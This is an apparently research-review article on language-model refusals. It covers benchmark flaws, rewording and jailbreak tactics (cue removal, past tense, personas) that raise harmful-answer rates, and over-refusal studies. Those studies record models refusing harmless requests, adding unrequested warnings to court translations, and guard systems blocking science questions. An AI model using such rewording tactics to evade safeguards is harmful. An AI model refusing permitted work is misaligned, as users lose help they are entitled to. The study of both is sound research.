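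Recent models may be less sensitive to tone. In its 2025 tests, OpenAI found that changing only the style of a harmful request rarely got Claude Opus 4 or Sonnet 4 to comply.

### Alarming words in public test sets

If models partly respond to alarming words, they will do best on test sets that contain many of them. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) looked for these triggering cues in AdvBench and HarmBench. They listed the 40 most frequent words, two-word phrases and three-word phrases across the two sets, and marked those with openly negative or sensitive meanings. Some, such as "steal", are alarming on their own, while others, such as "without getting caught", become alarming in a harmful request.

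The lists show that such cues are common but don't give the share of prompts that contain one. Golchin and Wetter also say that real attackers rarely use such blunt language. They don't compare the prompts with a sample of real harmful requests, so this claim is plausible but untested.

Their evidence of repetition is firmer. They scored every pair of prompts for similarity in meaning, with 1 meaning identical. More than 45% of the 520 AdvBench prompts were near-copies at a threshold of 0.95, and more than 11% were at 0.99. At 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench prompts were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. HarmBench had much less repetition, with 16% duplicates at 0.85, compared with 3.5% in a GSM8K sample of the same size.

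Near-copies make a test seem more precise than it is. Golchin and Wetter cut AdvBench from 520 prompts to 207 by keeping one prompt from each group of near-copies, at a threshold of 0.9. If the near-copies add no new information, the margin of error for a model's score is about 1.6 times as wide as one calculated from all 520 prompts. Repetition can also bias the score, since a request that appears in a dozen versions counts a dozen times.

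### Removing the cues

Golchin and Wetter then had a model rewrite the prompts to remove the cues while keeping the harmful purpose and relevant details. They tested ten models on both versions, and added a third public set, StrongREJECT, to check whether the effect extended beyond the first two. The table shows harmful response rates before and after rewriting for five of the models, and the average for all ten.

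| Model | AdvBench | HarmBench | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.9% → 82.6% | 11.0% → 78.5% | 0.3% → 86.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 (Sonnet 4 on StrongREJECT) | 2.4% → 79.7% | 8.5% → 70.5% | 1.0% → 74.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.0% → 81.2% | 0.5% → 89.0% | 0.0% → 84.0% |
| Grok 4 | 17.9% → 90.8% | 36.0% → 80.0% | 20.5% → 93.4% |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.5% → 87.0% | 4.0% → 70.5% | 1.4% → 84.0% |
| **Average of ten models** | **3.9% → 87.5%** | **10.6% → 79.1%** | **3.5% → 88.1%** |

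These rates mean that models refused, on average, at most about 12% of the rewritten AdvBench prompts and 21% of the rewritten HarmBench prompts. For the rewritten prompts, an answer counted only if it was unsafe and practical enough to use in the real world, a stricter standard than for the originals. The grader, GPT-5.1, agreed with the majority of three human experts on the safety of 90 out of 100 answers. The experts agreed with one another 82% of the time.

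Golchin and Wetter's experiment can't establish their conclusion that refusals depend largely on triggering cues, because the rewritten prompts also had a different setting and only implied their harmful purpose. Any of these changes could have caused the additional harmful answers. A cleaner test would replace only the alarming words, then keep those words and change everything else. The results do show that models, including some from 2025 and 2026, can score well on all three sets and still fail very often on reworded prompts.

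Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) give more direct evidence in *False Sense of Security* that surface features distinguish the prompts in public harmful sets from harmless ones. They trained a simple classifier that uses only which words and short phrases a prompt contains. It separated the two groups with an accuracy of 84% to 100%, usually above 95%. AdvBench's near-copies would make this easier, since a random split puts some near-copies of the same prompt in both the training and test portions.

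The same team trained classifiers on the internal activity of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, then replaced the prompts' harmful content with innocent content but kept the sentence structure. The classifiers labelled only 8% to 37% of these new prompts harmless. When the team also rephrased the innocent prompts, accuracy on AdvBench and HarmBench rose to between 83% and 100%. The classifiers had learned to associate harm with a type of sentence as well as with alarming words. This doesn't prove that the models' own refusals depend on the same features, but if they do, a public set would do little to reveal it. Statements about a user's identity may also act as cues. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) found that models refused much more often when users stated their identity than when they only wrote in dialect.

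### A published prompt and its paraphrases

Developers' training data may contain the public prompts that researchers use to test models. The usual worry is that a model will learn to refuse those exact prompts and little else. Singhania and colleagues suspected this had happened with MultiJail.

Aithos' *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data* reports the opposite pattern for a prompt about insider trading that has been public since November 2023. Aithos wrote 200 paraphrases of the prompt, 50 in each of four length groups, from much shorter than the original to much longer. It then gave the original and every paraphrase to each model 100 times and recorded how often the model made the illegal trade.

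Qwen 3 complied in about 31% of runs with the published prompt, but almost never with the much shorter paraphrases and rarely with the much longer ones. Llama 3.3 complied in more than 85% of runs with the published prompt. It refused reliably only when the paraphrase was much shorter, and complied with the others at high but variable rates. Claude Sonnet 4 refused every version. Aithos infers that Qwen and Llama may have seen the published prompt in training and developed a blind spot around it.

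The models' behaviour is weak evidence for this. Aithos did not examine their training data, and some older models also did worst on the published prompt and paraphrases of similar length, including Claude Haiku 3, which should not have had access to the prompt during training. Aithos suggests that the prompt's length, structure and framing may be unusually good at producing the behaviour, which could also explain the newer models' results. Researchers published the prompt in a demonstration that GPT-4 would trade on inside information, so it had already proved effective. Most paraphrases of an unusually effective prompt will probably work less well, whether or not a model has seen the original.

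All 201 versions also describe the same scenario, so the sample is effectively small, even though a hundred runs give a reasonably precise rate for one prompt. To show that exposure causes the effect, researchers would need to train two copies of a model, one with the published prompt in its data and one without, and repeat this for many prompts.

### When a new wording changes the request

One objection to all these tests is that a reworded request may deserve a different answer. In one of OpenAI's examples, a question about effective ways to promote racism became one about how people had promoted it in the past. Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 described apartheid laws, segregation and propaganda, much as a history textbook might. OpenAI lists this as a failure, but refusing the question would make a model less useful to students and teachers.

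In another example, a request for help deceiving a restaurant inspector was reworded as a question about how owners had done this in the past. The past tense made the request look more innocent, but OpenAI's o4-mini still described in detail methods that an owner could use today. Graders can distinguish such an answer from harmless history only if they judge what it would enable someone to do. A grader that assumes every reworded prompt is still harmful will count some good history answers as failures.

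The reply partly applies to Golchin and Wetter too. They know the purpose of each rewritten prompt because they started from the original, but the model receives only the new version, and an honest user might send something very similar. Still, the grader judged nearly all the unsafe answers practical, so innocent wording can't excuse all of the failures. A model that refused because of the harm would withhold dangerous details whatever the apparent purpose, and help with the rest.

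A better test would pair each reworded harmful prompt with a harmless one in the same tense, tone and setting. A model that answered both would have missed the harm, and one that refused both would be reacting to the wording. None of the refusal tests described here did this systematically, so they are clearer evidence that wording affects refusal than of how models interpret the reworded requests.

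### What a high score on a public set means

A high score on AdvBench or HarmBench shows that a model refuses most harmful requests that are direct and similar to those in the set. This is useful to know because some people do ask directly. A poor score is even more informative because it shows that plain requests are enough to get harmful answers.

A model that refuses most of the harmful prompts in a benchmark may still answer the same requests in other words, and benchmark scores can be a poor guide to which of two models would refuse the reworded requests more often. On the original HarmBench prompts, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 0.5% and Grok 4 to 36%. On Golchin and Wetter's rewritten versions, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 89%, the highest rate of all ten models, and Grok 4 to 80%.

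## How does training data lead models to refuse harmless requests?

Training a model only on harmful prompts paired with refusals can't teach it when not to refuse. After such training, the Llama 3 model that Xue and colleagues tested refused all of their harmless rewrites of the training prompts. Adding harmless prompts with helpful answers corrects this only if those prompts contain the features that the model would otherwise link to refusal.

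Suppose a training set has 5,000 harmful prompts with refusals and 20,000 harmless prompts with helpful answers. The word "kill" appears in 200 of the harmful prompts and two of the harmless ones. Refusal is the right answer to 200 of the 202 prompts with that word, or 99%, so the model can predict refusal on these prompts almost perfectly from the word alone. Another 20,000 harmless prompts about cooking and travel would hardly change this, because few would contain the word. But adding 200 harmless prompts that ask how to kill weeds or kill time would cut the share to about 50%, and the model would have to use the rest of the prompt to better predict whether to refuse.

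### Paired prompts

Researchers can check for this problem with harmless prompts that share words with harmful ones. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 25 harmless questions of each of ten types. Some use a word with two meanings, such as "kill" in "kill a Python process", which means to stop a computer program. Others ask about violence in a video game, the definition of a crime, a historical atrocity or a fictional character's private details. The team then changed as few words as possible to make harmful versions, such as a question about killing a person. A model that reacts only to the shared word will treat both versions alike.

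The table shows the results for models from 2023. A system prompt is a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's message.

| Model | Harmless, fully refused | Harmless, partly refused | Harmful, fully refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, original system prompt | 38.0% | 21.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 2 70B, no system prompt | 14.0% | 15.6% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2.0% | 97.5% |
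| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% | 87.5% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% | 23.5% |

With its original system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 24 of the 25 questions about things that are safe only because of their setting, such as a video game or a sport. Röttger and colleagues attribute most failures to "lexical overfitting", in which the model relies too heavily on particular words. They suspected that words like "killing" appeared mostly in harmful prompts in Llama 2's safety data, but they couldn't check because Meta hadn't published the data.

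Training data can't be the whole explanation, since removing the system prompt cut Llama 2's full refusal rate from 38% to 14% without changing its weights. GPT-4's failures were also narrower than we would expect from a general sensitivity to alarming words, as 13 of its 16 full refusals concerned the private details of fictional characters.

XSTest contains only short, single questions in English, and its team warns that a good score doesn't show that a model handles harmless requests well in general.

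### How a word can come to trigger refusal

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested how particular words in the training data affect refusals. They used 256 harmful prompts containing the words "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" or "shoot", with about 51 prompts for each word. They trained one model on answers that explained what was wrong with each request but left out stock refusals such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request". They trained five other models on the same prompts, adding a stock refusal to the answers for a different word each time. The models therefore differed only in which word, if any, was paired with the stock refusal.

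They then gave each model 50 harmless prompts for every word. The table shows how many it answered.

| Word in the harmless prompts | No stock refusals in training | Stock refusals with a different word | Stock refusals with this word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 80% | 80–86% | 70% |
| Kill | 82% | 80–86% | 76% |
| Money | 60% | 42% | 36% |
| Steal | 64% | 64–70% | 52% |
| Shoot | 88% | 88–90% | 72% |

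For each word, the model trained on stock refusals to prompts containing it answered the fewest harmless prompts with that word. Of the 24-percentage-point drop for "money", 18 points also appeared in the four models trained with stock refusals for other words, so only 6 points, or three prompts out of 50, were specific to "money". The specific effects for "shoot" and "steal" were larger, at 16 and 12 points. About 51 examples were therefore enough to make a model more likely to refuse harmless prompts containing a particular word, although most of the models still answered more than half of the harmless prompts that contained their word.

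### The preferred answers in Helpful and Harmless

Kim and Kim wrote their training answers to a plan, but answers in widely used datasets can be much less consistent. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited Anthropic's 2022 Helpful and Harmless dataset, which developers have used to train more than 200 models.

The dataset has two parts. For the helpful part, about 73% of the total, crowdworkers asked a model for advice or assistance and chose the more helpful of two answers. For the harmless part, they tried to provoke harmful output and marked the more harmful of two answers, which made the other the preferred answer. The harmless part therefore consists largely of harmful prompts.

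Anthropic gave the crowdworkers no definition of harm because it wanted more varied conversations. Some asked about violent crimes, while others asked about farts or what the model would write in alphabet soup. When Chehbouni and colleagues sorted the prompts into ten groups by topic, one group contained prompts that were irrelevant to harm. The dataset doesn't label how serious each prompt is.

The team then read about 4,200 preferred answers from the harmless part, a random 10% sample.

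| Type of preferred answer | What the model did | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Declined for safety reasons, or explained why the subject was harmful | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful | Wrote nonsense, repeated the question or didn't understand it | 44.5% |
| Harmful | Gave a harmful answer that was less bad than the alternative | 43.7% |

The researchers did the labelling themselves, and only one of them read most of the answers. When two people labelled the same 400 answers, their agreement was moderate (a kappa of 0.50), but they put similar numbers in each category. The overall proportions are therefore more reliable than any single label.

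A preference label shows only that one answer was better than another, so the preferred answer can still be unhelpful. But developers often fine-tune a model on the preferred answers before preference training. With this dataset, the model would learn from nearly four times as many unhelpful answers to the harmful prompts as acceptable ones.

Such data can be of higher quality. Chehbouni and colleagues also read the 58 harmlessness examples in a public benchmark partly derived from Anthropic's red-teaming data and judged 62% of the preferred answers acceptable, but that set is too small to train a model on.

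### Identity terms and retraining

The two parts of the dataset also mention different groups of people. Chehbouni and colleagues counted how often 50 identity terms appeared and found that "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more common in the harmless part, while "old", "young" and "American" were more common in the helpful part. A model could therefore learn to associate some groups with refusal, as it might the word "kill". The consequences would be worse, because people who mention their own religion or ethnicity would get less help.

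To test this, the team trained three older models that had not had extensive safety training: GPT-2 Large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B. It trained each on one of three versions of the data: the helpful part alone, the full dataset, or a filtered version without conversations whose prompts contained any of the 50 terms. The team fine-tuned the models on the preferred answers, applied direct preference optimisation, and tested them on XSTest with 25 answers to each prompt. The last column of the table is the selectivity measure that Aziz and colleagues use, calculated from the team's figures.

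| Model | Training data | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Helpful only | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0 |
| GPT-2 | Full | 33.7% | 61.2% | 27.5 |
| GPT-2 | Filtered | 23.2% | 49.2% | 26.0 |
| Pythia | Helpful only | 0.1% | 1.4% | 1.3 |
| Pythia | Full | 16.0% | 44.2% | 28.2 |
| Pythia | Filtered | 17.2% | 39.3% | 22.2 |
| OPT | Helpful only | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.9 |
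| OPT | Full | 26.0% | 62.5% | 36.6 |
| OPT | Filtered | 21.4% | 59.3% | 37.9 |

Adding the harmless part of the dataset to the training taught all three models to refuse, but many of the refusals were failures to answer. When the team asked how to terminate a contract, Pythia replied that it didn't understand the question. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of GPT-2's answers after training on the full dataset, and in 0.1% after training on the helpful part alone. The team thinks this is probably because so many of the preferred answers were unhelpful.

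The filtering results are harder to interpret. GPT-2 refused fewer harmless prompts after training on the filtered data, but its refusals of harmful prompts fell by slightly more. OPT became only a little better at refusing harmful prompts but not harmless ones, and Pythia became worse at it. Filtering removed 6,724 conversations, about 4% of the total. If they all came from the harmless part, that part would have lost about 16% of its examples, which could lower both refusal rates regardless of the words in those conversations. A better comparison would remove the same number of harmless-part conversations that contain no identity terms.

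A second test gives stronger evidence that the terms themselves affect refusals. The team took 25 harmless XSTest questions about nonsensical discrimination, such as why a certain group can't travel through time, and inserted each of the 50 terms in turn. After training on the full dataset, GPT-2 refused 92% of the time for "African American" and 88% for "Hispanic", but only 30% for "young" and 20% for "older". Only the terms varied, so they must account for the differences. After training on the filtered data, GPT-2 refused less often for almost every term.

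The reported refusal rates may be too high. Chehbouni and colleagues counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so they may have included answers that reject a nonsensical question because it has no sensible answer, which XSTest's rules accept. This alone would not explain why GPT-2 refused so much more often for some groups than for others.

### Matching harmless examples to harmful ones

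If a model refuses harmless requests because they contain words it has seen mainly in harmful prompts, training it on harmless examples with the same words should reduce these refusals. Xue and colleagues tested this by comparing 248 matched examples, which were their innocent versions of the harmful training prompts, with about 22,000 everyday instructions. The table shows results for Llama 3 after supervised fine-tuning.

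| Test | Before training | With everyday examples | With matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests refused | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| School maths problems refused | 0.0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Database tasks refused | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| Harmless JailbreakBench prompts refused | 10.0% | 96.0% | 56.0% |
| Harmful SORRY-Bench prompts answered | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

The matched examples greatly reduced over-refusal, even though there were far fewer of them. They seem to have worked because they were similar to the harmful prompts. When the team rewrote the harmful prompts into harmless examples that kept fewer of the original details, the refusal rate for everyday requests rose from 21.1% to between 54.6% and 60.3%.

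The remedy only partly worked. The model still refused about four times as many everyday requests as before safety training, and over half of JailbreakBench's harmless prompts, which resemble its harmful ones. It also answered more of the harmful prompts. This increase was larger with reinforcement learning, where switching to matched examples cut refusals of the harmless JailbreakBench prompts from 67% to 18% but raised the share of SORRY-Bench prompts answered from 8.2% to 25.3%. Some of these answers may be harmless, since the team identified refusals only by stock phrases.

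### Changing how the model refuses

Developers can also reduce over-refusal by changing only the training answers. Kim and Kim trained models on the same 256 harmful prompts with different kinds of answer. Llama 3.1 answered 39% of XSTest's harmless prompts after training on stock refusals followed by a reason, 71% after training on the reasons alone, and 80% when each reason named the particular request and its danger.

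The effect on safety was small. Llama consistently answered between 2% and 4% of AdvBench prompts, although the share it answered from another set of malicious instructions rose from 2% to 6% with reasons alone. On four harder test sets, the average was about the same with and without the stock refusal.

The main problem may be the fixed opening rather than the apology itself. When Kim and Kim began every reason with "Thank you for asking!", the share of harmless prompts answered fell from 71% to 44%, even though the phrase has nothing to do with refusal. Varying the stock refusal among 15 wordings raised the share from 39% to 55%. A plausible explanation is that the model can easily learn when to begin with a fixed phrase, and a single alarming word may be enough to trigger it.

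### Over-refusal in other languages

The experiments above used English prompts, but over-refusal also depends on language. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues, 2026) studies users who can't avoid disturbing material. Staff at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court use language models to draft translations and summaries of criminal cases, some of which describe rape or child abuse.

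The team took 100 extracts from public rulings, produced versions in German, French, Italian and English, and asked five models to translate or summarise them. The different language combinations produced 5,200 prompts, each run three times. Llama 3.3 refused 6.4% of translation requests and 7.2% of summary requests, while GPT-OSS refused 7.0% and 14.7%. Gemma 4 and Apertus almost never refused, but they often added warnings about the content, which court staff can find distracting or take as an attempt to influence their judgement. Qwen3 neither refused nor added warnings.

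The language of the requested translation made a large difference.

| Model and behaviour | German | French | Italian | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, refusals | 1.9% | 13.6% | 4.6% | 5.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, refusals | 6.6% | 8.2% | 9.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, warnings | 11.7% | 8.7% | 4.5% | 12.8% |
| Apertus 70B, warnings | 3.9% | 5.7% | 2.3% | 20.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B, warnings | 21.4% | 23.4% | 20.2% | 41.2% |

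All four languages are high-resource, so a shortage of text is unlikely to explain why Llama refused seven times as often in French as in German. Wuhrmann and colleagues suggest that developers applied safety training unevenly across languages. Uneven training would fit the different pattern in each model, but they didn't examine the training data.

They also found that when the instruction was in the same language as the extract, the odds of refusal were about 1.6 times as high for Llama and 2.6 times as high for GPT-OSS. The extracts and tasks were the same in both cases, so this comparison is more reliable than comparisons between languages, which may partly reflect differences in machine translation.

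The team chose the 100 most severe of 648 extracts, so these rates don't represent ordinary court work. Still, the study shows that over-refusal can persist in models that handle older tests such as XSTest, which Wuhrmann and colleagues describe as largely solved by current models.

Developers can fix some of the problem without retraining. In a smaller test, a one-sentence system prompt identifying the model as an assistant at the court roughly halved Llama's refusals. Removing the model's refusal direction eliminated them but also made the model much more likely to comply with harmful requests.

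Akinode and colleagues tested models on harmless prompts with African settings in English and six African languages. The models often refused close to half of the prompts overall. Off-topic or incoherent answers were more common in the African languages, and this difference was clearer than any difference in refusal rates.

### Commercial models in 2025 and 2026

Developers of commercial models often report very low over-refusal rates, but a model with a low average can still refuse too many harmless requests on particular subjects. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of harmless requests in Anthropic's tests and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 0.05%, according to the review *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card, Alignment and Safety*. The refusals were mainly on prompts about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking. In 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity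 requests in its coding tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones.

Guard models that run alongside a model may also keep users from getting its answers. Claude Fable 5, released in 2026, has safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis found this happened on about 8% of the tasks in its general benchmark, mostly science questions. Another firm, Vals AI, recorded refusals on nearly all of its biology and cybersecurity questions.

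Anthropic reduced these false alarms in Fable 5.1 but deliberately kept a wide safety margin, so the safeguards still block some harmless uses. Better examples of harmless requests in the chat model's training data would not fix this, because a separate system decides what to block.

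## How much does adding more varied prompts help?

A developer who wants better refusals can collect more harmful prompts, collect more kinds of prompt, or write better answers to the prompts already in the training set. Many comparisons change two of these at once. If a model trained on a larger and more varied dataset is safer, we can't tell whether the size or the variety was responsible. The clearest evidence comes from training copies of one model on sets of equal size that differ in variety.

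### Equal numbers of prompts, different variety

Wu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *TRIDENT*, compared seven training sets this way. They measured each set's variety in vocabulary, harmful intent and jailbreak tactics. The simplest vocabulary measure was the number of distinct words divided by the total number of words. For tactics, they recorded how often known ones, such as role play, appeared. For intent, they had a model sort the prompts into 100 categories and calculated the entropy:

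H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of prompts in category i. A set with all its prompts in one category scores 0, and a set spread evenly over n categories scores log₂ n. The team's own prompts scored 6.21, equivalent to an even spread over about 74 categories. Six existing datasets scored between 5.08 and 5.56, equivalent to 34 to 47 categories. The 100 categories favour the team's dataset because they are subdivisions of the 14 kinds of harm used to generate its prompts. However, the dataset was also the most even under two other lists of categories.

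The team had an uncensored 8-billion-parameter Llama model write scenarios for each kind of harm, derive characters from them, and invent related characters. The model then wrote harmful requests in each character's voice. The team kept only requests that Llama Guard 3 classified as unsafe, and removed those too similar to others. GPT-4o mini wrote safe answers that explain the problem and suggest something constructive. The resulting set, TRIDENT-Core, has 26,311 examples. For TRIDENT-Edge, which has 18,773 examples, the team rewrote requests using six groups of jailbreak tactics, including putting them in the past tense, and kept the rewrites that got past Llama 3.1 8B.

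The team then fine-tuned the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B on 3,000 examples from each set. The table shows how often the models gave answers that received the highest of five possible harm scores, so milder harmful answers don't count. The averages are calculated from the team's figures and leave out two tests the team built from the training sets.

| Training set | Source of the answers | Two tests reworded with jailbreak tactics | Three other tests |
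|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 42.5% | 26.3% |
| HH_RLHF | Original dataset | 40.5% | 19.3% |
| SAFE_RLHF | Original dataset | 14.5% | 15.0% |
| WildChat | TRIDENT's method | 20.0% | 12.7% |
| AART | TRIDENT's method | 13.0% | 8.3% |
| AttaQ | TRIDENT's method | 17.5% | 8.0% |
| WildBreak | TRIDENT's method | 11.0% | 7.3% |
| TRIDENT-Edge | TRIDENT's method | 6.0% | 6.3% |

TRIDENT-Edge did best in both columns, but its lead over WildBreak was only one percentage point on the three other tests. Its lead was larger on the reworded tests, which used tactics that also appear in its training data. The gap between TRIDENT-Edge and HH_RLHF is weak evidence about the effect of the prompts, because the answers differed too. HH_RLHF comes from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless release, where Chehbouni and colleagues found that few of the preferred answers to harmful prompts were acceptable.

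With Gemma 7B, TRIDENT-Edge had a much larger advantage over WildBreak on the StrongREJECT test (18% against 49%), but the two scored about the same on JailBreakV. All the training prompts were harmful, which makes over-refusal likely. The team reports that training made the pretrained model more helpful, but before training it often repeated questions or gave irrelevant answers, so it had plenty of room to improve.

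### Removing one kind of variety

To test vocabulary separately, Wu and colleagues made two less varied sets of 3,000 examples from TRIDENT-Core, one by having a model rewrite the requests in simpler words and the other by selecting requests that closely resembled one another. After training on either set, about 19% of answers were extremely harmful, averaged over six tests, compared with 12% after training on an ordinary sample of TRIDENT-Core and 26% without training. Selecting similar requests probably narrows their topics as well as their vocabulary, so the rewritten set is the better test of vocabulary, though its simpler wording may have made some requests less clearly harmful.

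For intent, they compared training on only violent and non-violent crimes with training on all 14 kinds of harm. The narrow training worked slightly better on those two kinds and worse on the other 12. Del Pinal and colleagues found something similar when they trained models on a single kind of harm.

Varying the jailbreak tactics had the largest effect. The table compares training on past-tense requests, on requests rewritten with a group of methods called ReNeLLM, and on TRIDENT-Edge's mixture.

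| Tactics in training | Past-tense test | Test with adopted personas | Average of five other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 41% | 44% | 34.6% |
| Past tense only | 12% | 49% | 21.2% |
| ReNeLLM only | 20% | 36% | 16.6% |
| Mixture | 3% | 9% | 11.6% |

Past-tense training did not help with requests written in a persona's voice, so a model can learn to handle one unfamiliar style without learning to handle another. The mixture even did better on past-tense requests than training on the past tense alone, but variety may not be the only reason. The rewritten requests in TRIDENT-Edge had already got past Llama 3.1 8B, so they may have been more useful examples than the unfiltered past-tense ones. The mixture's scores also match those in the earlier comparison exactly wherever the tests overlap, which suggests that the team reused that model instead of training a new one on the same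 underlying requests as the other two.

### Choosing a few hundred examples

In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) varied both the number of safety examples and how they chose them. Developers often fine-tune a finished model on everyday instructions, which can weaken its refusals even if the new data is harmless. To counter this, the team added between 50 and 1,000 safety examples to 20,000 everyday ones, using Llama 2 7B for the main experiment.

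The safety examples came from a pool of 2,483, which included refusals of harmful prompts, safe but compliant answers to harmful prompts, and some harmless requests. The team first added 50 examples of one type at a time, and refusals of harmful prompts reduced harm the most. It then compared a random selection, one spread evenly across kinds of harm, and one spread evenly but containing only refusals. The table shows harmful response rates on a test with adversarial prompts. The rate was about 58% without safety examples.

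| Safety examples added | Random | Spread across harms | Spread across harms, refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7% | 49.5% | 46.9% |
| 100 | 38.7% | 37.1% | 31.4% |
| 150 | 27.4% | 23.4% | 20.4% |
| 250 | 14.4% | 13.3% | 11.9% |
| 500 | 8.7% | 8.4% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 7.1% | 6.4% | 6.3% |

At these sizes, the number of examples mattered more than how the team chose them. Going from 50 to 500 random examples reduced the rate by 42 points, while using either selection method in the table instead of random selection reduced it by at most 7 points at any given size. Another method, which picked the refusals most similar to labelled examples of each kind of harm, beat random selection by 14 points at 100 examples but by only 1 point at 150. Interpolating between the rows suggests that about 120 refusals spread across harms do as well as 150 random examples. Needing about 30 fewer examples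 helps if experts have to write each one, but matters little if a model can generate thousands.

Pham and colleagues state in their abstract that selection reduced harm by up to 41% with 0.05% additional data. The 41% matches their results for 100 selected examples compared with no safety data, but 100 examples is 0.5% of 20,000, not 0.05%. On the same measure, 100 random examples reduced harm by 22%.

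The table also shows diminishing returns. Doubling the random examples from 50 to 100 lowered the rate by 12 points, but doubling them from 500 to 1,000 lowered it by less than 2. One likely reason is that a model learns little from a prompt it would already refuse, because the training loss on that example is close to zero. Examples that resemble earlier ones therefore add less and less. Over-refusal on XSTest kept rising as the team added more examples.

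These small numbers were probably enough because the models already had some relevant ability. The same applies to the 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts that Aziz and colleagues used to recalibrate refusal, and to the 394 past-tense refusals that changed GPT-3.5 Turbo's behaviour. A few hundred examples may not be enough for a harm or language that a model has little ability with.

### Better answers to the same prompts

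Kim and Kim provide the cleanest evidence on the effect of answers. They kept the harmful prompts the same but replaced stock refusals with specific reasons, which greatly reduced over-refusal with little effect on safety.

Poor answers in the training data can also make a model less safe, however many prompts there are. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* describes an attempt to train three smaller models to copy the refusals of OpenAI's o1-mini, using about 28,000 prompts in ten languages. According to Lemofouet and colleagues, the training raised the rate of successful jailbreaks by up to 16.6 percentage points because some of o1-mini's refusals were ambiguous. Filtering these out reduced the damage.

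The prompts themselves were good. They came from XSafety, whose creators machine-translated 2,800 prompts and had professionals proofread them twice. The 28,000 prompts are therefore 2,800 requests in ten languages, which is less varied than 28,000 separate requests would be. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) uses the same prompts without supplied answers, which avoids copying another model's mistakes but makes the result depend on what the model has already learned.

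### Translating safety data or building on English

The simplest way to add a language is to translate English prompts and answers. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* proposed this in 2023 under the name Self-Defence, and mixed in general examples to keep the model from overfitting to refusal. Translations contain errors, and training on them can make a model less useful, so later methods use the model's own behaviour in English as a guide.

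Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, first measured how strongly a model prefers a safe answer to a harmful one. They averaged the log-probabilities of each answer's tokens (words or pieces of words), then subtracted the harmful answer's average from the safe one's. In Llama 3.1 8B, this gap was 1.58 in English and 0.05 in Swahili. On average, a token in the safe answer was about 4.9 times as probable as one in the harmful answer in English (e^1.58), but only about 1.05 times in Swahili.

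Their method trains the model to make the gap in other languages match the original English gap:

loss = (β × gap in the other language − original English gap)² + (change in the model's internal activity on English prompts)²

The constant β adjusts the scale, and the second term protects the model's abilities in English. Ordinary preference training only pushes the model towards the safe answer, whereas this loss also sets a target for how strongly the model should prefer that answer.

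The team translated 100 prompts with Google Translate to produce 700 preference pairs in English and six other languages, then trained a separate copy of Llama with each method on the same pairs. The table shows attack success rates on MultiJail. Any answer other than a meaningful refusal counts as a successful attack, so some of the answers counted may be irrelevant rather than harmful.

| Training method | English | Chinese | Korean | Arabic | Bengali | Swahili | Average |
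|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.6% | 20.3% | 52.4% | 16.8% | 49.5% | 37.8% | 31.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12.7% | 9.8% | 31.4% | 8.6% | 31.8% | 39.4% | 22.3% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 6.4% | 3.2% | 15.9% | 2.5% | 22.9% | 37.1% | 14.7% |
| Matching the English gap (MPO) | 2.2% | 1.0% | 4.8% | 1.9% | 12.4% | 10.8% | 6.0% |

Translated data helped in most languages, but it made almost no difference in Swahili with the two standard methods. Matching the English gap cut the Swahili rate by more than two thirds with the same data, so the number of prompts was not the main obstacle there. When the team used Swahili's gap as the target instead, the average rate rose to 44.5%, worse than with no training. In Gemma 2, which was safer to begin with, matching the English gap reduced the average only from 11.0% to 6.8%.

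Scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and conversation stayed about the same or improved slightly, but these tests don't measure refusal of harmless requests. All the languages in the table were in the training data, so the results don't show whether the method helps in other languages. Zhao and colleagues found that every method had diminishing returns from more data and that some of the standard methods eventually got worse.

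In *English as Defense Proxy*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) kept the harmful prompts in English, added an instruction to answer in another language, and paired each prompt with a fixed refusal in that language. Combining 50 AdvBench prompts with ten languages gave 500 examples. They compared this method with translating the prompts, the answers or both. The table shows Llama 3 8B's harmful response rates on MultiJail and its accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions.

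| Language of training prompts | Language of training answers | Harmful answers | Exam accuracy, English | Exam accuracy, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | No training | 10.9% | 61.0% | 47.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 1.1% | 56.0% | 25.2% |
| Translated | English | 0.8% | 57.0% | 19.2% |
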